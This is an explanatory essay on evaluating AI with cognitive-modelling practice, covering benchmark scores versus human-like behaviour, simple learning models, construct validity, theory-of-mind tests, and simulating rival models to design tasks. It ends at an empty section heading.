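# Using Cognitive-Modelling Practice to Evaluate AI: Task Design, Comparison with Human Data, and Precise Claims

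## Cognitive models and AI benchmarks

A cognitive model is a set of equations or a computer program that describes how people turn what they perceive and remember into behaviour. Psychologists use such models to explain how people learn, decide and reason, and they judge a model by comparing its output with what people did in an experiment. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly judge their systems by benchmarks, which are standard tests with an answer key. The two practices had much in common in the 1980s but later diverged. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that benchmark builders should borrow the modellers' methods, at least when they want to show that a machine thinks or perceives as people do.

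### Benchmarks

A benchmark has items, an answer key and a rule for scoring a system's answers. In the well-known MNIST benchmark, each item is a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, the key gives the digit, and the score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a full predictive benchmark: a learning problem (here, identifying the digit in a picture), a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a metric such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Benchmarks for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, usually have no training part. The developer trains the model on huge quantities of text for general purposes, and the evaluator just asks it the benchmark's questions.

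A score by itself supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Suppose a system answers 870 of 1,000 items correctly. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, 87% is a sound estimate of how often the system would be right on new items of the same sort if the test items played no part in building it, were drawn independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. With 1,000 items, sampling error alone is about two percentage points in either direction. Anyone who concludes from the score that the system can "recognise images" or "reason" has to state the extra assumptions behind that conclusion and find evidence for them. This is standard procedure in psychological testing but much less common in machine learning.

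### A small cognitive model, worked through

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019), Wilson and Collins describe computational models of behaviour as equations that link things an experimenter can observe, such as stimuli and past outcomes, to what a person does next. Their running example is a gambling task in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, whose payout probabilities the player does not know, and tries to win as much as possible.

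One simple account of how people play combines a rule for learning with a rule for choosing. The learning rule comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972 to explain conditioning, the process by which an animal comes to expect food or a shock after a signal. *PALMS* (2026), a paper on software for simulating such models, describes the rule as one of error correction: learning is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the prediction, so it slows down as predictions improve. For a slot machine with current estimated value V, a reward r and a learning rate α, the rule reads:

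new V = V + α × (r − V)

If a player chooses a machine they value at 0.5 and receives a reward of 1, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the machine's value rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. The values of the other machines don't change.

The second half of the model turns values into choices. People do not always pick the option they value most, so modellers commonly use the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. With two machines, A and B, and a number β called the inverse temperature, the probability of choosing A is:

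P(A) = exp(β × V of A) / [exp(β × V of A) + exp(β × V of B)]

If A is now worth 0.6, the other option is worth 0.5 and β is 5, the probability of choosing A is exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2.5)], or about 0.62.

The model has two free parameters, the learning rate and the inverse temperature. The theory does not fix their values, so the modeller chooses the values that best fit the data. The learning rate sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. At 0 the player never learns, and at 1 the estimate equals the last reward. The inverse temperature sets how closely choices follow the estimates. At 0 the player chooses at random. At very high settings the player almost always chooses the machine with the higher estimate, even when the estimates are as close as 0.51 and 0.49, an example from *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018).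 According to the same paper, most of the visible change in behaviour happens between 0 and 10.

Different combinations of the two parameters can produce the same predictions at first. Suppose a slow learner who follows the estimates strictly (α = 0.2, β = 20) and a fast learner who follows them loosely (α = 0.8, β = 5) both start by valuing each of two machines at 0.5, and both win on the first play. The model gives each of them a 0.88 probability of staying with the winning machine. If the second play on that machine pays nothing, this probability falls to 0.40 for the slow learner and 0.17 for the fast learner. Telling such players apart requires a sequence of choices, which is one reason modellers care so much about the order of trials and the design of the task.

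The model is also only one hypothesis among several. Wilson and Collins compare it with models of a player who presses buttons at random, one who repeats a choice that was just rewarded and otherwise switches, and one who tends to repeat past choices regardless of reward. Fitting all of these models to the same data shows which best accounts for the behaviour. Researchers still use the Rescorla–Wagner rule in this way, and now apply it to machines too. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced a language model trained on human choices, used a version with six free parameters as one of its comparison models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted the learning and choice rules to language models' gambling choices.

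### Human-level and human-like

A benchmark builder using the slot-machine task would probably score the share of plays on the better machine, so a program that found this machine quickly and never left it would score highest. A modeller would be more interested in how often people go back to the poorer machine, after which outcomes, and whether some people do so much more than others. The modeller wants to know whether the program behaves as people do, and why people behave that way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *CogGym*, between scoring against an objective key and comparing graded patterns of response across items, conditions and participants.

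A system is human-level on a task if it scores as well as people, by whatever method. It is human-like if its pattern of answers, errors, uncertainty and variation resembles people's, whatever its score. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this distinction central to their argument in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* and point out that a system can have either property without the other.

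Chess has examples of both. Chess engines are usually built to find the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) instead tested how well engines predict the move a human will make, using positions from online games between people. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, and Leela, a neural-network engine, both play far better than people, but Stockfish chose the human's move in only 33 to 41% of positions and Leela in at most 46%. Websites have long weakened Stockfish for ordinary players by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. These weakened versions were no better at predicting weak players' moves, and the strongest versions made the best predictions for players of almost every level. An engine can therefore win and lose about as often as a club player while making quite different moves.

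The same team then trained a network called Maia on human games, with a separate version for each band of playing strength. Maia's accuracy passed 50%, and each version did best on players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted blunders better than the other programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.6% for the original Maia and 57.1% for its latest successor on a later test set. A program that perfectly reproduced the moves of players rated 1100, including their mistakes, would itself play at 1100, on a site where the average rating was 1525. Such a program would be human-like but would fall short of "human-level" if that meant the site's average, so the term means little unless it specifies which humans.

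### From past tenses to answer keys, and back

In 1973 Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive science, complained that psychologists were testing one small hypothesis at a time and would never understand the mind that way. He wanted comprehensive models that could themselves perform the tasks. Many such models appeared in the 1980s, and researchers used data on human behaviour to decide between them (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Cognitive computational neuroscience*).

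The most famous case is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 chapter, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, which used a neural network to try to reproduce three stages that children go through. Young children use a few past tenses, most of them irregular, and get them right. Then they learn the regular ending and begin to misapply it, so that a child who used to say "came" now says "comed" or "camed". Later the correct irregular forms return. The network contained no rule about "-ed". It received pairs of sound patterns, a verb and its past tense, and adjusted its connections whenever its output was wrong. The evidence lay largely in the mistakes it made during training, and Rumelhart and McClelland even hoped to capture the shift from early errors like "goed" to later ones like "wented". An accuracy score at the end of training would not have included most of this evidence.

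Critics used the same standard. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. According to Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, they also objected that many of its errors were ones people do not make, such as "pang" for the past tense of "ping". Kirov and Cotterell showed that a modern network solved the accuracy problem, and they believed that it also handled invented verbs as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested this by training the network 20 times from different random starting points. On average, the networks were more than 99% accurate on the real verbs they had trained on. On invented verbs such as "scride", the correlation between their preferences and the answers of human volunteers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms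 and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Pooling the output of 50 networks, with each treated as one participant, still gave a worse fit than an older model built from explicit rules. Near-perfect accuracy on real verbs was therefore a poor guide to what people do with invented ones.

By then most of machine learning had adopted a way of measuring progress that did not require studying how people perform a task. Early AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, needed a way to tell whether it was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe DARPA's solution, the Common Task Framework of the late 1980s, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building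 systems, and unseen data for scoring them. The framework was easy to run and gave funders a number they could compare from year to year, and it became the normal way to show progress.

Large language models renewed psychologists' interest in testing AI because they can read the instructions of many experiments as ordinary text, with no special training for the task. From 2023, researchers ran classic studies on them in large numbers, but the findings conflict. Wu and colleagues cite some papers in which models reproduce human biases and well-known experimental effects, and others in which models differ substantially from people. One reason is that each team used its own set-up and a handful of models that soon went out of date. Another is that researchers relied too heavily on accuracy. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, equalled or beat people on most of four tests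 of analogy. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes how she and Martha Lewis repeated some of the letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

Broader test suites followed, but *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with people, notes that the closest earlier evaluations covered few models or few types of experiment and used human data only as norms or scaling constants, if at all. Calls for reform from the same period differ in what they recommend. Mitchell's essay, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, takes its methods from research on babies and animals, because a test that is valid for human adults may rest on assumptions that fail for a machine. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026)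 says that models should match human answers under human-like constraints, such as limited memory and learning from one experience at a time. The CogGym project has started to convert published experiments into a common format that works for both people and models.

### Five recommendations

The most direct attempt to turn modelling practice into advice for benchmark builders is that of Ying and colleagues, who also ran a study in which people often disagreed with the answer keys of existing benchmarks. They make five recommendations:

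1. Take the reference answers from people, and collect enough of them for the results to replicate.
2. Where a system is supposed to model a population, compare the spread of its answers with the spread across that population, instead of with the majority answer.
3. Let each person give graded answers and express uncertainty, and compare the system's gradations and uncertainty with theirs.
4. Begin with what psychologists already know about the ability in question, and spell out its parts and the behaviour each part should produce before writing any tasks.
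5. Design tasks rich enough to bring out the behaviour people show in real life, including ambiguous cases on which they disagree.

The advice applies to benchmarks that claim to measure human-likeness. Ying and colleagues say that it may not apply in the same way to theorem proving, protein structure prediction or tests set at the level of the best human experts, and that copying human mistakes could do harm where a correct answer exists. They think the practical case for the advice is strongest in moral judgement, humour and social appropriateness, where there is no agreed standard of correctness and they consider it a mistake to score responses against a single official answer.

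## Stating what the system is claimed to share with people

"This model understands other people as we do" could mean that the model gives the same answers as most adults, makes the same mistakes, or works out its answers in the same way. Each meaning needs a different test, and a system could pass one and fail the others. Cognitive modellers therefore write down their claim before they choose a task. A benchmark builder who does the same has to decide whether people are the right standard, how deep the similarity goes, which features of behaviour it covers, and which people it refers to. The builder also needs an explicit theory of the ability, because without one nobody can tell whether the tasks measure it.

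### When people are the right standard

People are the natural standard for judgements of humour or manners and usually a poor one for tasks with a correct answer, but the right standard also depends on what the system is for. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, for instance to pilot a study or try out a product. Real shoppers fall for some misleading discounts, so a simulated shopper that saw through all of them would be useless for this. Ying and colleagues also expect people to work better with machines that reason in familiar ways, because people can then predict what the machine will do next. Scientists have reason to study human errors even on problems with a known solution, since the errors give clues about how people process the problem.

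Human judgement is biased, so a benchmark that rewards likeness to people might seem to reward prejudice. Ying and colleagues concede that they have no clear answer to this. They think developers should keep some biases, such as racial and gender prejudice, out of AI systems. Other biases are useful shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, and an accurate model of human behaviour has to include them. It is also unclear how many human biases current models share. Ying and colleagues cite one study in which models lacked certain human error patterns and another in which the content of a reasoning problem affected models' answers much as it affects people's.

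Their reply works better for measurement than for training. An evaluator can report that a system shares a human prejudice without endorsing it, and the developer may want to know so they can remove it. But when developers train a system to raise its likeness score, reproducing the prejudice counts as progress. A builder can reduce this risk by reporting such items separately and leaving them out of the total.

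### Three levels of likeness

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises the computational level as what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level as the representations it uses and the steps it applies to them, and the implementational level as the physical hardware, such as neurons.

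A schoolchild, a pocket calculator and a printed table of products can all give 391 as the answer to 17 × 23. The child does long multiplication, the calculator does binary arithmetic, and the table does no arithmetic. They give the same answer but differ in procedure and physical make-up. The shared answer doesn't even show that they compute the same function, because the table may have no entries beyond 25 × 25.

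Ying and colleagues argue at the level of behaviour, which they consider closest to Marr's computational level, so on their view a system can be human-like whatever happens inside it. The label "computational" can confuse readers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) list several readings of Marr's top level, including an idealised competence and a specification of the mathematical function that the system computes. "Gives the same answers as people under these conditions" is therefore a clearer claim for an evaluator to make than "human-like at the computational level".

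Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use a simpler division between matching behaviour and matching computation. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by a procedure f, and a language model reads about the same action and infers M′ by a procedure f′. One can claim that the model gives the same answer as the person (M = M′), or that it also uses the same procedure (f = f′). A still stronger claim adds that this shared procedure consists of reasoning backwards from an action to its cause, using a theory of how mental states cause actions.

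Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from confusing these claims. Most positive findings show that models give the same answers as people. Researchers who report negative findings mostly use altered test items to argue that models reach those answers differently, which can be true even if the positive findings are also right.

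*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) pairs each of Marr's levels with a set of tools: computational modelling for the top level, the methods of cognitive psychology for the middle one and those of neuroscience for the bottom one. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined procedure, the middle level, in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had people and language models play a strategic game as an employee who chooses on each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computerised employer chooses whether to inspect. They compared several accounts of how a player decides. A player might repeat choices that were rewarded, track how often the employer inspects, or track inspections and also anticipate how the employer will react to the player's own choices. The last account fitted the human data best. One can therefore claim that a given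 language model plays this way too, and the claim fails if a simpler account fits its choices better. This evidence about procedure is indirect because it comes from choices alone.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and others gave two fairly small models stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify what the character believed and, separately, what was true in the story. This is evidence that the models represent the two separately. A claim that they do so in the same way as people would need comparable evidence about people.

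### Which features of behaviour, and which people

Suppose 100 people rate how acceptable it is to read a partner's messages, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half answer close to 10 and half close to 90, so the average is 50. A model that always answers 50 matches the average, even though nobody gave an answer near 50. A model whose answers fall into the same two clusters matches the distribution, but may still miss the differences between individuals. People who object to reading messages probably also object to opening letters, whereas the model's answers to the two questions might be unrelated. The evaluator could also test whether changing the question affects the model as it affects people. If people's ratings rise by 30 points when they learn that the partner gave permission, a human-like model's ratings should rise by about as much. On questions with a correct answer, the evaluator can also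 compare which items people and the model get wrong, and which wrong answers they choose.

In the inspection game, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, resembled people on one of these features but not another. It earned 26.6 points per round on average, which was not significantly different from what people earned. But Sohail and colleagues found that people differed from one another in how often they switched between working and shirking more than the runs of any model did. The data are therefore compatible with the claim that GPT-5 earns as much as people on average, but count against the claim that its runs vary as much as people do. GPT-5 did better than people in a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, so the claim that it scores as they do would be false for that game.

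The result also depended on the instructions. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 18.5 points per round, far fewer than people. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it scored 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human average. The claim that GPT-4.1 plays this game as well as people is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompt.

A claim that a system resembles people should also specify which people. In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2024), Ivanova advises evaluators to name the human population they are comparing with. Psychologists have relied too heavily on educated participants from rich, industrialised democracies, and the same groups have written a disproportionate share of the text that language models learn from. Agreement between a model and these participants may therefore be weak evidence that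 the model resembles people elsewhere, and results in English may not hold in other languages. Age also matters. In a well-known study by Michal Kosinski, which Hu and colleagues review, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Sohail and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 36, so a model could match the children in Kosinski's comparison and still perform well below these adults.

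A cognitive model may describe one person's strategies and mistakes across related problems, or the overall pattern of answers in a group. Ying and colleagues consider the group the natural comparison for systems that learned from the writing of very many people. They add that when a model takes on the profile of a particular person or subgroup, its answers should be consistent with one another in the way that person's would be, and pooling many such profiles should reproduce the population's pattern of answers. A large set of sampled answers can easily fail this condition. An evaluator therefore has to say what one run of a model represents. Sohail and colleagues counted each run as a participant, which gave them 2,099 machine participants from a handful of models.

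### Constructs and construct validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an ability, such as reasoning or theory of mind, that they cannot observe directly and so infer from performance on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. For GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

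A system can do well on a task without having the ability the task was meant to test, and researchers may not notice. In the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012, a machine had to work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer, and the designers thought a machine would need knowledge of the world to get both versions right. By 2020, language models were scoring over 90%. Ivanova describes how other researchers then deleted the first half of each sentence, or the two candidate nouns. This removed the information needed to work out the answer, but the models still scored above chance, so some of their success came from associations between words.

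Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The tasks should cover all the important parts of the construct, and scores should predict performance outside the test. Scores should also agree with those on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with those on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to mathematics benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and this agreement should be specific enough to distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities.

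Published benchmarks often lack such evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only around two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 53% had evidence of construct validity, 35% were compared with similar benchmarks and 32% included a human baseline. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

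These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. The figures may also make the field look better than it is, since the 53% includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic, and an argument for validity can be wrong.

Bean and colleagues recommend that builders define the construct precisely, say which aspects they are leaving out, and measure its parts separately. Where experts disagree on a definition, it helps to say what the construct is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Ying and colleagues ask for a "meta-theory" that defines the construct and predicts what behaviour each part should produce when the experimenter makes the task harder, withholds information or limits the available resources. These predictions,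 or behavioural signatures, connect the theory to the tasks.

### The case of theory of mind

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. A child who says "in the basket" has understood that Sally holds a false belief. Children usually begin to pass between the ages of three and five. Many AI benchmarks consist largely or entirely of such stories, and some researchers have concluded from the results that theory of mind has emerged in language models.

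This conclusion seems hasty given how many abilities psychologists include under the term. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) found 220 measures in 830 studies and sorted the abilities they test into seven categories: understanding emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs, and non-literal speech such as sarcasm or white lies. Within these they distinguished 39 narrower abilities, such as tracking a belief about an object's location, as in Sally-Anne, and understanding that two people can want different things. The inventory covers only children under six. A full list for adults would probably be longer, since the understanding of sarcasm and social gaffes keeps developing through adolescence.

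The review also excluded three abilities from the construct: empathy (catching another person's emotion), recognizing feelings from a face or tone of voice, and guessing them from the situation alone, such as inferring that people in black at a cemetery are sad. A language model could answer many questions about characters' feelings by guessing from the situation, so a benchmark that didn't exclude such guesses would overstate the model's theory of mind.

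Ying and colleagues attribute the narrowness of AI benchmarks to a poor grasp of the psychology, but psychologists' own tests set a narrow precedent. Beaudoin and colleagues found that 75.5% of the studies they reviewed used a measure of belief understanding, and 47.7% used the Sally-Anne type. Only 4.3% measured the understanding of intentions. They also criticise tests with just one or two items and the small number of measures with documented reliability or validity. An AI benchmark based on a famous psychology test may therefore have the same weaknesses.

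Testing a language model raises further problems. Hu and colleagues compare the Sally-Anne task with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its forehead, researchers infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test might still be a good one for children.

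A language model can pass in several similar ways. Its developer may have trained it on the published items, or on items that earlier versions failed. Such training adds correct answers without improving the underlying method. The model may also rely on general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

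A model's failures can also be misleading. In one well-known altered story, a transparent bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Models that had handled the original story still predicted that a character who read the label would expect chocolate. Critics assumed that people would find the change trivial, and took the result as proof that the models had no real theory of mind. A later experiment found that people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did worse still. The altered story also requires the reader to know what transparency implies and to combine this with the character's point of view, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps.

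The wording of an item can also hint at the answer. One published item introduces a wrong label with "yet, confusingly", which may lead the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that verbs such as "thinks" made two families of open models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even when the character's belief was true.

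Ying and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues as showing that success on such tests often reflects language skill instead of reasoning about minds. This overstates Hu and colleagues' findings a little. Their paper is a review with worked examples, and its examples of misleading wording mostly explain why a model might fail, not why it might succeed. The paper does establish that a Sally-Anne score, high or low, has several possible explanations, and that a benchmark builder has to rule some of them out. Newer models still have this problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests but remain sensitive to simple changes of format, and a model that correctly predicts what someone will do does not always act on the prediction.

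### Testing a definition instead of a famous task

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues define theory of mind as a theory in the literal sense, a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, so that it works the same way in different settings. It should also be consistent, so that predictions from mental states to actions agree with inferences from actions back to mental states. Each property has its own test, and the tests for abstractness and consistency do not require the machine's theory to resemble the human one.

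To test coherence, the researchers described a man in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each held apples, oranges or both. They varied the contents, the man's beliefs about them and his tastes, which gave 243 combinations, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its answers agreed best with a model of human reasoning that combined beliefs, desires and effort, and less well with versions that left out any of these. This was a fairly easy test, since the full model predicts the box in 85% of cases.

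The researchers then moved the same problem to a film festival, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. One film started in 5 minutes and another in 90. If GPT-4o used one abstract theory, its predictions in the two settings should have been closely correlated, but the correlation was only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), while those about desires hardly did (0.18). It also failed the consistency test, because when the researchers gave it the mental states it had inferred from an action, it often did not predict that action.

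Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o handles social tasks without a theory of mind. Their evidence that it is inconsistent is strong, but their conclusion depends on a standard that they did not check against people. They expected correlations close to 1 but give no figure for human participants, who may not treat a long wait and a walk across a room as equivalent burdens either. They also tested only one model, in November 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Researchers can apply the same definitions and tests to the newer models.

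Other definitions would lead to other tests. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have been building and testing machine theory of mind without rigorously defining it. Psychologists also disagree about whether people understand others by using a theory of how minds work, by imagining themselves in the other person's place, or through a specialised module in the brain. Cuzzolin's first principle is that a theory of mind must be continually updated from experience. This would rule out a language model that stays fixed after training, however well it answers, unless learning within a conversation counts. Evaluators therefore have to say which definition their test is based on, though they need not settle the dispute.

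### Whether human constructs carry over to machines

Even a good theory of a human ability may not fit a machine. Psychologists often identify the parts of a trait by looking at which answers people tend to give together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing. Personality questionnaires typically produce five such clusters of answers, known as the "Big Five".

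*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and others gave a Big Five questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five expected clusters. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how consistently the items of a scale are answered, was sometimes acceptable, and in those cases an evaluator who checked only alpha would have missed these problems.

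Other results are more favourable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study in which a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Poor results may also be due to the questionnaire. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes work by Ye and others, who inferred models' values from free text instead of from ratings. Their method largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in human values, which conventional questionnaires had not. So if a model's responses lack the human pattern, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the construct, but a good reason not to compare its scores with people's.

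*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes measurement invariance a formal condition for such comparisons. Roughly, this means that a given level of the trait must lead to the same answers in both groups. If a model agrees with everything while people don't, its higher sociability score may reflect only its habit of agreeing. The evaluator first checks that the items form the same clusters in both groups, and then that they relate to the trait in the same way and on the same scale. A difference between averages means that one group has more of the trait only if these checks pass.

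For an ability such as theory of mind, researchers would give many models at least two quite different tests of each part of the ability, plus tests of other abilities that use stories of similar length and difficulty. If two tests of belief understanding correlate no more strongly with each other than with a reading comprehension test, there is little reason to treat their average as a measure of belief understanding. *CogBattery* carried out a similar check on groups of cognitive tasks. These correlations describe how models differ from one another, so a claim about how one model works also needs tests within that model, such as those for abstractness and consistency.

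### A worked claim

An evaluator can now turn "this model has theory of mind" into a testable claim. The table gives two of the many claims that sentence could stand for. The first is about behaviour and uses people as the standard. The second is about procedure and follows Muchovej and colleagues' definition.

| Choice | Claim about behaviour | Claim about procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the construct | Predicting where someone will look for an object that has been moved | Linking beliefs and desires to actions |
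| Level | Answers only | The model uses one theory in both directions |
| Aspect | Change in answers when the character sees the move | Agreement between predictions and inferences |
| Population | English-speaking adults in Britain, as a group | None; the standard is consistency |
| Conditions | New short stories in English; one dated model version; a fixed prompt with no examples | The same model version and prompt; two settings with the same logical structure |
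| Refuted if | Any rate differs from the human rate by more than 10 percentage points | The mental states it infers from an action often fail to predict that action |

Here is an invented example of how the first claim could fail. Half the stories ask where the character "will look" and half ask where the character "thinks" the object is. When the character has missed the move, people name the old place 92% of the time with either wording. When the character has seen it, they name the old place 6% of the time with "will look" and 8% with "thinks". The model names the old place 96% of the time with "will look" and 97% with "thinks" when the character has missed the move, and 8% and 35% when the character has seen it. Three of the model's rates are within 10 points of the human ones, but the last is 27 points too high, which refutes the claim.

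Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the model gets 87.5% of the stories right and people get 92.5%, a gap that many would consider small. The verdict also depends on the human data. If the word "thinks" had pushed people to 35% as well, the model's errors would have been evidence for the claim. The evaluator also chooses the 10-point margin, and should fix and justify it before seeing the model's answers.

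If the model had met the first claim, it would have matched British adults on short English stories testing one of the 39 abilities in the children's inventory. The evaluator could not yet say anything about desires, intentions or sarcasm, or about how the model arrived at its answers. Each of these needs a separate claim with its own tasks and conditions for failure.

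## Designing tasks that separate rival explanations

A precise claim is useful only if some task could prove it wrong. If two explanations predict the same behaviour on a task, the results cannot show which is right, however many people or machines are tested. Modellers therefore work out what each explanation predicts before they collect data, and they change the task if the predictions are the same.

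### Simulating the rivals first

Wilson and Collins set out a procedure for designing such tasks in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The modeller starts by naming the mental process under study and the hypotheses to tell apart, then checks that the task engages that process. For example, a gambling task in which players can only win cannot show how people weigh losses against gains. Next, the modeller writes down the rival explanations as models. Each rival should be plausible and developed as carefully as the modeller's favourite.

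The modeller then simulates each model doing the task as an artificial participant, and analyses its choices the same way they will analyse the human data. If the rival models make similar choices, the modeller redesigns the task.

Wilson and Collins's example has two slot machines and 1,000 plays. One machine pays out with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Consider three of their artificial players, with settings chosen for illustration:

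- The random player picks either machine with equal probability.
- The win-stay-lose-shift player repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not, except on 10% of plays, when it picks at random.
- The value learner uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 2, so it learns slowly and follows its estimates loosely.

The table shows roughly what each would do over a long run of plays.

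| Player | Rewards in 1,000 plays | Repeats after a win | Repeats after a loss | Repeats after a loss on the better machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 660 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value learner | 660 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

Total reward can be used to identify the random player but not to separate the other two, which both spend about 77% of their plays on the better machine. The win-stay-lose-shift player leaves that machine whenever it gives no reward, while the value learner leaves because it doesn't always choose the machine it estimates to be better. Luck alone moves either total by 15 or 20, so a small difference between two real players would not be evidence that they use different strategies.

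The probability of repeating a choice after a loss easily separates these two, at 0.05 against 0.46, but on this measure the value learner looks almost like the random player. Its 0.46 is an average over two kinds of loss. After a loss on the better machine, it repeats its choice with probability 0.74, because one bad result hardly changes a good estimate. After a loss on the poorer machine, the probability is only about 0.23. Counting only losses on the better machine distinguishes all three players.

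Even this statistic depends on the model's settings. When a value learner has a learning rate of 1, its estimate for each machine is the last result from that machine. If it also nearly always chooses the machine with the higher estimate, a loss on the better machine leaves both estimates at zero, so it stays half the time, like the random player. After a win, though, it almost always stays, which distinguishes it from the random player. This is why Wilson and Collins advise simulating each model over a range of settings and looking at more than one statistic.

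Simulation can also show that a task will fail to separate two models. Suppose one machine always paid and the other never did. A strict win-stay-lose-shift player and a value learner that follows its estimates closely would both find the paying machine within a few plays and stay there. Neither would ever lose on it, so the most informative situation would never arise. Making the better machine less reliable would fix this. Wilson and Collins add that, in their experience, researchers rarely learn much from modelling when simple statistics like these show no effect.

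Response times can also separate rival explanations. When a box hides part of a circle, people may mentally fill in the hidden part or process only the visible fragment. Asking them to name the shape would not show which they did, because they could infer the answer from the fragment. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describe a better task, in which participants see the partly hidden shape and then judge whether two new shapes are identical. If they have filled in the circle, they should respond faster to a pair of whole circles than if they had processed only the fragment, and experiments have confirmed this. Peters and Kriegeskorte propose using such tasks as benchmarks for neural networks, which can label objects as accurately as people without representing them as whole objects.

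### From slot machines to benchmark items

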